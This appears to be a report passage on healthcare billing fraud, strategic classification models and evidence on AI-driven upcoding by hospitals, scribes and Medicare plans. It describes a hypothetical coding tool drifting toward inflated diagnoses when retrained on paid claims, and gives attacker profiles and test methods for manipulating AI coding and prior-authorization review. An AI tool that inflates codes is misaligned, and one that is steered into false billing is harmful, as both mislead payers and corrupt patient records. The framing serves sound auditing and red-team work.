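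*Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) examines lawsuits that accused hospitals of admitting emergency patients who did not need inpatient care. The suits began at different times, so the researchers could separate their effect from general trends. Admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points and death rates did not rise, which suggests that many of the earlier admissions had been unnecessary, although it does not show that hospitals knew this. Medicare saved an estimated $1.3 billion over five years.

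Small companies are harder to deter. In *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, Leder-Luis and Malani (2025) apply Becker's logic to healthcare, review the evidence on enforcement, and conclude that civil suits are largely ineffective against small firms and that checks before payment work better. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a new wheelchair supplier has $50,000 in the bank, a $5 million judgment costs it $50,000, and only the threat of prison or a ban from billing can raise L further.

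The person who cheats may also have different gains and risks from the employer. A coder who gets a $500 bonus for raising the hospital's average payment may risk losing only a job, while the hospital collects much more and faces the lawsuit.

Low enforcement raises another problem for the theory. According to Leder-Luis and Malani, the federal government recovers more than $5 billion a year from anti-fraud enforcement, while its health programs made over $100 billion in improper payments in 2023. Many improper payments are mistakes, but the gap is large enough that Leder-Luis and Malani ask why providers do not commit more fraud. Some scholars attribute fraud to prices and payment rules, while the legal scholar David Hyman has argued that social norms are responsible.

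Norms could make a person more or less willing to lie. One doctor may exaggerate a patient's pain to get a treatment approved, despite earning nothing from it, while another may refuse to lie however much it would pay. The expected-gain formula leaves out both motives, so it is better for comparing two temptations for the same person than for predicting how many people will give in.

### Models that expect people to adapt

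A payer can design its model on the assumption that people will change what they submit, a problem computer scientists call strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school until parents learn the rule and fill their attics with unread books to raise the count.

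They described the problem as a game with two players:

1. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people.
2. The Contestant, who knows the rule, can change his attributes from x to y at a cost of c(x, y).
3. The Contestant scores +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change. The Jury scores well if its decisions are right for the original attributes.

Acceptance is worth 2 points more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant will change his attributes to gain acceptance only if this costs less than 2 points. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books because these children do well, and each extra book costs parents 0.1 points. Parents will then buy up to 19 books to get their child in. If the school requires 50 books, families that started with as few as 31 get in. If it requires 69, only families that started with at least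 50 get in.

Under the stricter rule, families that started with 50 to 68 books must now buy more. Similarly, a payer that demands extra documents for an expensive billing code stops some exaggeration but gives honest doctors more paperwork.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing attributes have a simple structure. Without that structure, finding a good rule can be computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when people gamed the system only a little. They argued that keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defense because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Medicare has little to keep secret, since the government publishes the risk adjustment model that sets payments to private plans.

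The original game includes a cost for changing one's attributes but no punishment for lying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a penalty of 2 if the lender detects the lie. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender keeps the same scoring rule but the chance of detection is 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential.

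In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, as in the expected-gain formula, the applicant responds only to the chance of detection multiplied by the loss. A 40% chance of losing 2 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 4. But the two policies affect honest people differently when an audit wrongly flags them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild ones.

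A payer can also stop paying for the diagnoses that people inflate most easily. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) tested this on simulated Medicare patients whose reported diagnoses increased with their weight in the payment formula. A suitably tuned formula could keep many of its diagnoses and still predict costs fairly accurately after the manipulation.

### Who is most willing to game a payment model

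Most work on strategic classification assumes that everyone faces the same known cost of cheating. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, dropped this assumption in order to find the health plans that a payer should audit first. In their model, each plan chooses the share of its members to report with a diagnosis so as to maximize:

R(d) − λc(d − d\*)

In this formula, d is the reported share (not the chance of getting caught) and d\* is the true share. R is the payment, which rises with d. The function c is the cost of exaggeration, which grows faster the further d moves from d\*. The gaming deterrence parameter, λ, measures how heavily that cost weighs on a particular plan, so a plan with a low λ is more willing to game.

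Nobody can calculate λ from the reported share alone. In the simple case where R(d) = d and c is the square of the exaggeration, the plan's best choice is to report d\* + 1/(2λ). If the payer sees a diagnosis reported for 10% of the plan's members, λ could be any value from 5 upward. It is 5 if every reported case is false, 10 if the true share is 5%, 50 if the true share is 9%, and infinite if the plan is completely honest.

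Ranking plans by this lowest possible value, which is 1/(2d) here, can give the wrong order, as Chang and colleagues show with an example of two plans. The table adds the number of false diagnoses for plans with 10,000 members each.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming deterrence parameter (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True share with the diagnosis | 5% | 12% |
| Reported share | 10% | About 14% |
| False diagnoses | 500 | About 167 |
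| Lowest possible λ, given the reported share | 5 | 3.66 |

Plan 1 invents three times as many diagnoses as Plan 2, whose members are sicker. But Plan 2 looks worse because it reports more illness and has the smaller number in the last row, so an auditor who used this ranking would start with the wrong plan.

The solution is to compare what the two plans would report about the same people. If Plan 2 had Plan 1's members, it would report 5% + 1.7%, or 6.7%, while Plan 1 reports 10%. Chang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the plan that would report more for the same members always has the lower λ. This ranks the plans by λ without revealing its value for any of them. No patient belongs to both plans at once, so the researchers use statistical methods to compare similar patients in different plans, much as a medical study compares similar patients who received different drugs.

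They first tested the approach on synthetic data with 20 agents (plans or other organizations that might game a model) and 500 people per agent. When the agents' populations differed strongly, auditing the seven top-ranked agents caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method for finding unusual records caught 52%, and picking seven agents at random would catch 35%.

The researchers also calculated a score that averages the results over every possible number of audits. With the largest differences between populations, their best method scored 0.84 and random selection scored 0.47. Ranking agents by their reported rates did worse than random selection, scoring 0.30. When the populations were alike, their method lost its advantage over the search for unusual records, with scores of 0.61 and 0.65. All the simulated agents behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so these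 results show how well the method works if the theory is right.

The test on real data was much weaker. Chang and colleagues used 2018 records to match similar patients among 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, then compared how often those patients had a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. Data from private plans are not widely available, so the researchers treated each US state as an agent, although no single organization decides what a state's doctors report.

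They then compared the resulting order with 104 statistics about healthcare in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits earlier suspicions about upcoding. The correlations were small, between 0.22 and 0.29, and only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05. Among 104 unrelated statistics, about five would fall below that threshold by chance. The result is not evidence that any provider or state did anything wrong.

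The method could fail because it assumes that plans never underreport illness, that they all face the same payment and cost functions apart from λ, and that the available data capture every relevant difference between their patients. It also attributes all remaining differences to gaming, so it will rank a plan as more willing to cheat if that plan sends nurses to test members for diabetes and finds real cases that other plans miss.

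### Telling false diagnoses from real ones

A year later, several of the same researchers addressed this last problem in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Their method relies on the fact that a false diagnosis, unlike a real disease, doesn't affect a patient's health. Suppose a disease raises the risk of death within a year by 20 percentage points. If the members a plan reports as having it have a risk only 15 points higher than similar members without the diagnosis, about a quarter of the reported cases are probably false.

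They applied this to people who had switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. As a check, they included diagnoses that do not affect payment, which plans have no financial reason to invent. The estimated rate of false reports was close to zero for those diagnoses and clearly above zero for two that do affect payment, including malnutrition. They broke down only one paid diagnosis by insurer, and two of the five insurers had rates significantly above zero. These are statistical estimates about unnamed companies, and no court has tested them.

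The estimate depends on the disease being equally dangerous in both groups after adjusting for age, previous illnesses and similar factors. A plan that looks hard for early, mild cases would report people who rarely die, and the method would count some of their diagnoses as false. The researchers also treat diagnoses in traditional Medicare as genuine, although the earlier study looked for upcoding there. If some of those diagnoses are false, the method will tend to underestimate upcoding in private plans.

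### A template for attacker profiles

An attacker profile lists the facts a tester needs to estimate the terms of the expected-gain formula. The table shows one for the hospital manager who wants pneumonia stays in the top payment group. The $3,638 figure comes from the earlier pneumonia example, and the other hospital details are invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The organization, and the person who would carry out the attack | The hospital, whose manager earns a bonus |
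| Payment rule | What the payer pays for | A fixed sum per diagnosis group |
| Inputs | What the attacker can change | Templates for doctors' notes |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the rule and the model | Knows the payment groups and sees the coding tool's suggestions, but not how it works |
| Gain | Extra payment per success | $3,638 |
| Scale | How often the attacker can repeat it | 200 stays a year |
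| Cost | Setup, plus the cost of each attempt | A few hours to change the template, then almost nothing |
| Reviewer | Who sees the output before and after payment | A hospital coder, then perhaps an auditor |
| Record | Past conduct of this kind, and its legal status | Columbia/HCA, settled in 2000 |

The case in the last row closely matches the example. Leder-Luis and Malani describe it as a lawsuit over billing for severe pneumonia when patients had simple pneumonia, and list the settlement at $840 million.

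The inputs and the attacker's knowledge help a tester estimate q, and they also limit what a fair test may do. The manager in the example can reword a template and watch how the coding tool's suggestions change, but cannot compute the tool's gradients, so a tester would learn little about this hospital from a white-box attack. The reviewer affects both s and d. A coder who deletes an unsupported diagnosis lowers s, and reporting it to the compliance office also raises d. To estimate L, a tester has to look at who gets the money, because a large hospital has more to lose than a company that opened last month.

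Past cases can also help show the scale of fraud and how to detect it. Einav and colleagues trained a model on prosecutions from the nine federal districts where strike forces operated between 2009 and 2013, then used it to predict which home health agencies elsewhere would have been prosecuted if a strike force had been there. They estimated that fraudulent agencies received 3.4% of Medicare's home health spending in 2008, or about $520 million. These agencies tended to have healthier patients than average and to depend on a few doctors who referred very large numbers of patients. A profile of such an agency should therefore include the referring doctor among the people who can change the AI's input.

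The record of prosecuted fraud is biased toward conduct that prosecutors notice and can prove. Leder-Luis and Malani analyzed 5,663 Justice Department press releases from 2013 to 2023 about Medicare and Medicaid fraud. Unnecessary care was the most common type, and pain medicine was the most common specialty, partly because of the many opioid cases. Providers who gave worse care than they billed for appeared less often. Leder-Luis and Malani warn that a lack of prosecutions does not prove that no fraud occurred. If a tester finds no past case for a profile, as with changes to the pixels of a medical image, the profile can stay on the list, but its values for s and d are guesses.

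## Inflated diagnoses and service levels

Upcoding is harder to prove than billing for a visit that never happened, because the patient and the treatment are real and only the billed diagnosis or service level is inflated. Hospitals, medical practices and private Medicare plans can raise their income this way. Economists measured upcoding at hospitals and plans well before AI could read medical notes, and their methods help in judging the newer claim that AI tools are driving up medical bills.

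### Hospitals and the top payment group

A hospital controls its doctors' notes, the templates for those notes, the questions its documentation specialists send to doctors, and the final codes. A coding tool reads the notes and suggests codes, then Medicare's grouping program turns the final codes into a payment group. The grouping program follows published rules, so a hospital can get the payment group it wants by submitting the codes that produce it. A misleading note would therefore have to deceive the coding tool or the human coder.

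Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, measured how often hospitals put Medicare patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections into the most expensive payment group. Between 1989 and 1996, the share rose 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 at hospitals that stayed for-profit, and 37 at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. All the hospitals faced the same payment rule, and it is hard to see why patients would have become so much sicker at the ones that converted. But the comparison cannot identify which codes were false, and some of the rise may have been lawful.

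Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied a 1988 change in Medicare's payment rules. Many diagnoses had two payment groups, and until then patients went into the higher-paying one if they had complications or were over 69. When Medicare dropped the age criterion, the higher group contained sicker patients on average, so its price rose, and the gap between the two prices widened by different amounts for different diagnoses. Hospitals moved more patients into the higher group where the gap had widened most, and for-profit hospitals did so most strongly. Dafny estimated the extra revenue at $330 million to $425 million a year and found little sign that hospitals treated these patients more intensively. This is stronger evidence of inflated diagnoses than a general rise in severity, because changes in patients' health would not be expected to follow changes in Medicare's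 prices.

Hospitals can misreport even a measurement as simple as birth weight. German hospitals have received more money for lighter premature babies since 2003, and the payment jumps at eight birth weights. If one of these thresholds is 1,500 grams, a hospital earns more by recording a 1,510-gram baby as 1,490 grams. Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What Explains DRG Upcoding in Neonatology?*, compared birth records from before and after the change and found more babies than expected just below the thresholds afterward. They estimated that hospitals had shifted at least 12,000 babies below a threshold and gained more than €100 million. This was more common where the payment jump was larger and for babies who were likely to need costly treatment, so some staff may have been compensating for payments they thought were too low.

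Auditors can search for such patterns without proven cases to learn from. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) ranked hospitals using 11.2 million Medicare claims from 2017. They looked for hospitals that cost more than their patients' medical histories would predict, used rare patterns of codes, or had a different mix of payment groups from similar hospitals. The Justice Department had named 21 of the 50 most suspicious hospitals in press releases about fraud, compared with one in 20 hospitals nationwide. Those releases also cover other conduct, such as kickbacks, and the remaining 29 hospitals may have done nothing wrong.

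Comparisons between hospitals make upcoding riskier for a hospital that does it alone. They would work less well if most hospitals bought similar coding tools and their codes rose together, because no hospital would stand out.

### Private plans and the recorded diagnosis

A private Medicare plan has less direct control over its members' diagnoses, since doctors record most of them. But it can pay doctors to look for certain conditions, send nurses to members' homes, or search old charts for unreported diagnoses. The government's formula then adds up the published weights for each member's diagnoses. Any AI is used before this calculation, in the software that searches the charts.

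Upcoding by private plans is difficult to measure because healthier people may be more likely to join them. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by studying whole counties. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the health of the county's older population does not change, so its average risk score should not change. But the average rose as private plans gained members. Geruso and Layton calculated that the same person has a risk score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. For a plan that receives $1,000 a month for an average member, this would be worth $720 to $1,920 a year. The difference was larger in plans with close ties to the doctors who record the diagnoses.

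Not all of this difference comes from false diagnoses. Traditional Medicare gives most doctors little reason to record every chronic illness, so private plans may record some patients' illnesses more accurately. For the same reason, MedPAC's official estimates don't measure false diagnoses alone. MedPAC calculated that Medicare would pay private plans $84 billion more in 2025 than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare, and it attributed about $40 billion of this to heavier coding. Most of the rest came from members who cost less than their diagnoses predict. For 2026, MedPAC estimated a total of $76 billion.

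Lawsuits show how the extra diagnoses can get into the record. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs health plans and hospitals, agreed to pay $556 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The Justice Department alleged that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits, sometimes more than a year later. In March 2025 Seoul Medical Group, a chain of practices that treated members of private plans, and related parties agreed to pay more than $62 million over allegedly false diagnoses of spinal conditions. According to the government, when a plan questioned one of these diagnoses, the group got a radiology company to write reports that appeared to support it. Both cases ended without a finding of liability.

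If the allegation about the radiology reports is true, a model that checked each diagnosis against the chart would have approved the false ones. To catch those, its designers would need to compare the reports with the original scans.

The government also disputes how plans submit their data. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 Blue Cross Blue Shield updates* reports that Elevance Health, a large insurer, could lose the right to enroll new members in some plans over what CMS called "substantial and persistent noncompliance" with the rules for submitting risk adjustment data. This accusation does not mean that the diagnoses were false. The insurers' trade group, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), has asked CMS to regulate the AI coding tools used in risk adjustment.

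### Ambient scribes and the office visit

American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, with Level 5 the highest. The level depends on how long the visit takes or how complex the doctor's decisions are, and the note is the evidence for both. An ambient scribe drafts that note from the conversation, so a practice can influence it through what the doctor says aloud, which template the software fills in, and what the doctor leaves uncorrected.

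Suppose a woman comes in with a sore throat and mentions that her blood pressure pills make her dizzy. If the doctor changes the dose and the note records it, the practice can rightly bill for a higher level of service than for the sore throat alone. If the doctor only suggests discussing the dizziness next time, a draft note that lists high blood pressure as a problem treated that day overstates the visit. An insurer that sees only the two notes could not tell which was accurate.

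The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, published a report on AI and healthcare costs in October 2026. According to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026), the report describes an AI scribe rollout in clinics and emergency departments that was followed by a 5% rise in Level 5 visits and a 7% rise in Level 4 visits by established patients. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per doctor per month, a figure that *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) attributes to one health system.

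One level is worth about $50, judging by what insurers save when they pay for a visit at the level below (Advisory Board, 2026). At that rate, $1,004 a month would require moving about 20 visits up one level, or roughly one per working day. Few doctors or auditors would notice a change that small.

Other estimates vary widely. Advisory Board also cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which physicians who used a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year, a quarter of the PHTI figure. Axios reports on a case study of Suki, a scribe company, that found gains of up to $1,000 a month per provider. In Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*, Suki puts the benefit at $54,000 a year per user, but that figure comes from seeing 5% more patients, which requires no change in coding. The same article covers an earlier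 PHTI report in which two health systems saw billing rise after they adopted scribes, while others saw no effect.

By 2026 PHTI was more certain. In January it brought together executives from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government, and its *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes from the discussion that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity and medical spending. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told STAT News reporter Trang (2026) that hospitals, insurers and investors all agreed about this in private. The agreement is notable because the admission could cost hospitals money. However, they agreed only that codes are rising, and could still disagree about whether the higher codes are correct.

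Advisory Board reports that many insurers now look for practices with unusually many Level 4 and Level 5 visits and pay for those visits one level lower. This makes upcoding less profitable but also penalizes accurate claims. If a practice bills 100 visits at Level 5 and 80 of them are coded correctly, paying all 100 at Level 4 saves the insurer $5,000, including $4,000 from the correctly coded visits. The practice also has a new reason to exaggerate, since it can expect the insurer to discount whatever it reports.

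### The Blue Cross estimates

In September 2026, BCBSA reported that more intensive billing for inpatient hospital stays cost its member insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). These insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the cost was a little under $5 per person per year. Diagnoses beyond the main reason for the stay accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Diagnoses of anemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, also rose, but blood transfusions did not.

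The $942 million figure comes from a comparison with an earlier year, when fewer hospitals had AI, not with a group of hospitals that had none. It therefore includes every cause of the rise in recorded severity, such as older patients or newly hired coders. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that BCBSA's Luke Chalker acknowledged that several factors contribute. It also notes that the release names no hospital or software company and does not establish that any particular diagnosis was improper. According to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, asked reporters why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. She allowed that some of the new coding might be correct but thought upcoding more likely.

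An earlier BCBSA study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, March 2026), explains its method more fully. Using hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, it estimates what insurers would have paid in the later years if the share of stays coded as complex had stayed at its earlier level, and attributes the difference to coding. Suppose a complex stay costs $15,000, a simple one costs $10,000, and the complex share rises from 50 to 55 in every 100 stays. The insurer pays $1,275,000 instead of $1,250,000, and the method attributes the extra $25,000 to coding, even if five more patients really did have complications.

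The researchers then compared the 10% of hospitals where the complex share grew fastest with the rest. The share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the fast-growing group and from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its growth. That group also started 4.4 points below the others, so catching up could explain about a third of its 13-point rise. It does not explain why the group ended 4.4 points above the others.

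The most detailed evidence concerns anemia after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays, while the share of stays with a transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the diagnosis went from 7.9% to 8.2% of stays. Transfusions are a crude check on whether the added diagnoses were accurate, since doctors often treat milder anemia with iron, which a hospital claim may not list.

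One insurer went further and audited patients' charts at a hospital system that had raised its rate of anemia diagnoses from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for anemia. If those charts were typical, fewer than 4.7 in every 100 mothers had a supportable diagnosis. The hospital system may then have found up to about two real cases per 100 that it used to miss, but it also billed for at least 18 that it should not have. The insurer had a financial interest in the result, and Wennberg and colleagues give neither the number of charts nor the criteria. The hospital system was deliberately chosen as an extreme case, so the result does not apply to hospitals in general.

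In the March study, Wennberg and colleagues base their argument on timing and do not compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that did not. They list announcements by hospitals and software companies from the same period, and cite earlier research that found recorded severity rising between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI reached hospitals. Digital Health Insights notes that the study is not definitive about the cause. BCBSA nevertheless estimated in its press release that AI-enabled coding might account for $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide. These figures should not be added to the $942 million, because the periods overlap and the populations differ.

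### Fuller records or false ones

LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling coding tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation. Hospitals agree. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (AHA, 2026) calls the accusations of upcoding unsubstantiated, and HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, quotes an expert who credits the increase in BCBSA's March data to more accurate records. The argument is plausible because a tired doctor may treat a complication and forget to write it down, and before AI the hospital would have lost the money.

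The flat transfusion rates are weaker evidence against this argument than BCBSA suggests. Chalker reasons that sicker patients should receive more treatment, which is a good reply to the claim, also made by the AHA, that patients have become sicker. But if doctors had been treating anemia all along without recording it, better records would raise the number of diagnoses without changing the number of treatments. To distinguish better records from inflated diagnoses, a researcher has to find out what happened to the patients who received the new codes.

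| Evidence | If records became fuller | If diagnoses were inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Total treatments at the hospital | No change | No change |
| Care of the newly coded patients | Someone tested for, monitored or treated the condition | Often nobody did |
| Chart review by doctors who do not know which codes AI suggested | Most new codes meet clinical criteria | Many do not |
| Diagnoses that do not affect payment | They rise too | They rise much less |
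| Later health of the newly coded patients | Similar to others with the diagnosis | Closer to people without it |
| Corrections | The tool removes wrong codes as well as adding missing ones | The tool mostly adds codes |

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Newly found cases may be milder than earlier ones, which also weakens Zapzalka and colleagues' method. Doctors can disagree about the criteria for a diagnosis, so a chart review needs a fixed standard and more than one reviewer. A hospital could strengthen all of these tests by giving the tool to randomly chosen doctors first and comparing their codes with those of doctors still waiting for it.

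A diagnosis can also be accurate but not worth paying for. Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate but some make no difference to the patient's care. PHTI warns that heavier coding would raise costs even if it were accurate. Payers set their prices when hospitals recorded fewer diagnoses, so if every hospital now records twice as many real complications, spending rises even though nobody has cheated. A red team cannot fix this, because the remedy is to lower the prices.

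### A coding tool without an attacker

A tool can inflate bills even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Software companies advertise higher revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one company that claims its scribe earns hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician per year, and another that promises a fivefold return on its coding software from the first day. Such advertising is lawful, but it indicates that the companies expect their customers to measure revenue.

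A hypothetical coding tool can suggest a major complication worth $3,638, as in the pneumonia example. Its designer has to decide how likely the complication must be before the tool suggests it. If a wrong suggestion costs $5 of a coder's time and the coder keeps only the correct ones, suggesting complications with a 10% chance of being real is profitable, because each suggestion brings in $364 on average.

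Real coders make mistakes. Of 100 such suggestions, 10 are correct and 90 are wrong. If the coder accepts all the correct ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, the hospital adds 28 complications, of which 18 are false. It collects $36,380 it was owed and $65,484 it was not owed. The vendor's claim that the tool recovered missed diagnoses and the insurer's claim that most of the new codes were wrong would both be true.

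The tool may get worse over time if its developer retrains it on claims that insurers paid. It would learn which diagnoses insurers pay for, which are not always the ones patients have. Nobody would have to write a misleading note or hide an instruction, so a red team that tested only for deliberate attacks would miss the problem. Testers can find it by giving the tool ordinary charts with known diagnoses and counting both the false codes it adds and the true ones it omits. The errors should be about equally common for diagnoses that raise the payment and for those that do not.

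Responsibility under the False Claims Act depends largely on what people knew and when. The hospital's first false codes might be honest errors. If an internal audit then found that 18 of 28 new complications were false and the tool stayed in use unchanged, the hospital could be liable, and so could a vendor that knew about the errors. The doctor who signs an inaccurate note and the coder who accepts an unsupported suggestion may share the blame, but they have the least power to change how the tool works.

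The Independent Health case is a precedent from before generative AI. The New York State insurer agreed in December 2024 to pay up to $98 million to settle claims that it had submitted unsupported diagnoses for its Medicare plans. The government alleged that a subsidiary, DxID, had searched patients' records for extra diagnoses and asked doctors to confirm them after the fact. DxID's former chief executive agreed to pay $2 million personally. The settlement did not establish liability, but the Justice Department pursued both the company that searched the charts and the insurer that received the money.

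Inflated diagnoses can harm patients as well as raise bills. According to Bot Mutiny, Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells AI billing software, opposes coding with no human involved, partly because a false diagnosis can become part of the patient's medical record. A later doctor might then treat an illness the patient never had. The government seems ready to accept higher bills for now, since Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term but thinks the long-term savings will be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

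### Three attacker profiles

The table fills in the template for each kind of organization. The hospital's gain comes from the earlier pneumonia example, the practice's from the $50 difference between visit levels, and the plan's from the earlier example of chronic lung disease. With invented figures for scale, the yearly gain is $727,600 for the hospital, $120,000 for a practice with ten doctors, and $240,000 for the plan. A single false code is worth about 70 times as much to the hospital as to the practice, but the practice has many more chances to add one, and each is easier to defend. Chang and colleagues' ranking method could help a payer choose which plans to audit first.

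| Field | Hospital | Medical practice | Private Medicare plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The hospital; managers may earn bonuses | The practice; doctors may earn a share | The plan, and sometimes doctors who share its revenue |
| Payment rule | A fixed sum per diagnosis group | A fee for each visit, by level | A monthly sum that rises with recorded diagnoses |
| Inputs | Notes, templates, questions to doctors, codes | What the doctor says aloud, templates, edits to the draft | Chart searches, home visits, requests to doctors |
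| What reads them | A coding tool, then Medicare's grouping program | An ambient scribe, then the payer's claim screening | A chart-search tool, then the government's risk formula |
| Knowledge | Published payment rules; sees the tool's suggestions | Published visit rules; sees each draft | Published weights; may own the tool |
| Gain | $3,638 per stay | About $50 per visit | $2,400 per diagnosis per year |
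| Scale | 200 stays a year | 20 visits per doctor per month | 100 false diagnoses among 10,000 members |
| Cost | A few hours to change a template | Almost nothing | Staff or software to search charts |
| Reviewer | A hospital coder, then perhaps an auditor | The doctor, then perhaps an insurer that pays one level lower | The plan's own compliance staff, then perhaps a government auditor |
| Record | Columbia/HCA, settled in 2000 | Higher billing after scribe adoption; no proof that the codes were false | Kaiser Permanente affiliates, settled in 2026 without a finding of liability |
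| A fair test | Reword a template, keep the patient's facts the same, and see whether the codes change | Mention a problem without treating it, and see whether the draft lists it as treated | Supply charts with old or ruled-out illnesses, and see whether the tool reports them as current |

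## Manipulation on both sides of prior authorization

A hospital that upcodes gets a higher price for care it has already given. In prior authorization, the provider and the payer dispute whether the payer will cover the care at all. Each controls part of the process, so either can push a model toward the wrong answer.

### One request, from criteria to appeal

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization before January 2026, when CMS began a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, one technology company in each state uses AI to review requests. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

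Suppose a 70-year-old man in Ohio has back pain, and his doctor recommends a steroid injection near the spine. Under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the request goes through these steps:

1. **Criteria.** Medicare's coverage rules determine what the patient's record must show. For this example, assume they require six weeks of physical therapy first.
2. **Supporting record.** The doctor sends the request and the relevant notes to the company.
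3. **Automated screen.** The company checks that the form is complete, then uses software to help compare the notes with the criteria.
4. **Human review.** A clinician must confirm that the request fails the criteria before the company refuses it. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
5. **Resubmission.** After a refusal, the doctor can send the request again as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.
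6. **Appeal.** If the doctor gives the injection despite the refusal, Medicare denies the claim. The doctor or patient can then appeal.

The doctor can also skip the request, give the injection and send a claim. The company then reviews the notes before Medicare pays.

| Step | What the provider can change | What the payer or its contractor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Which treatment to request, and for which diagnosis | How strictly to read a vague rule |
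| Supporting record | What the notes and letter emphasize, omit or invent | Which documents to demand, and whether a missing one means refusal |
| Automated screen | The wording, and the number of attempts | The score a request needs for automatic approval |
| Human review | What the doctor tells the reviewer | The time allowed per case, and whether reviewers see the software's suggestion first |
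| Appeal | Whether to appeal | How clearly to explain a refusal, and how fast to reply |

WISeR gives providers unusually good feedback on how the reviewers decide. The reviewing company must explain each refusal in detail and may offer advice while the doctor is still filling in the form. This help can lead an honest doctor to a missing document, but a dishonest doctor can also use it to learn which answers lead to approval. A realistic test of such a system should therefore allow several attempts, with each refusal explained before the next attempt.

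A provider becomes exempt from review for at least a year by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and getting 90% of them approved. A provider that submits exactly ten can therefore have one refused and still qualify, but not two. The company cannot earn anything by refusing an exempt provider's requests, so both it and the provider have a financial interest in whether a second request is refused.

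### Doctors who shade a request

Some American doctors admitted to misleading insurers long before AI could help them do it. *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) analyzed a 1998 survey of 720 doctors. To obtain coverage for a patient in the previous year, 39% had at least "sometimes" exaggerated the severity of a condition, changed the billing diagnosis, or reported symptoms that the patient did not have. Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to use these tactics. The 39% figure combines all three tactics, so the share who invented symptoms could be much smaller, and the survey is now 28 years old.

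Physicians are also more willing to deceive an insurer when the patient badly needs the treatment. *Lying for Patients* (Freeman et al., 1999) surveyed 169 internists about hypothetical cases. About 58% accepted deception to get a patient heart bypass surgery, but fewer than 3% accepted it for cosmetic nose surgery. Internists do not perform bypass surgery, so the fee is unlikely to explain their answers. They were probably motivated by concern for the patient, which is one of the motives the expected-gain formula leaves out.

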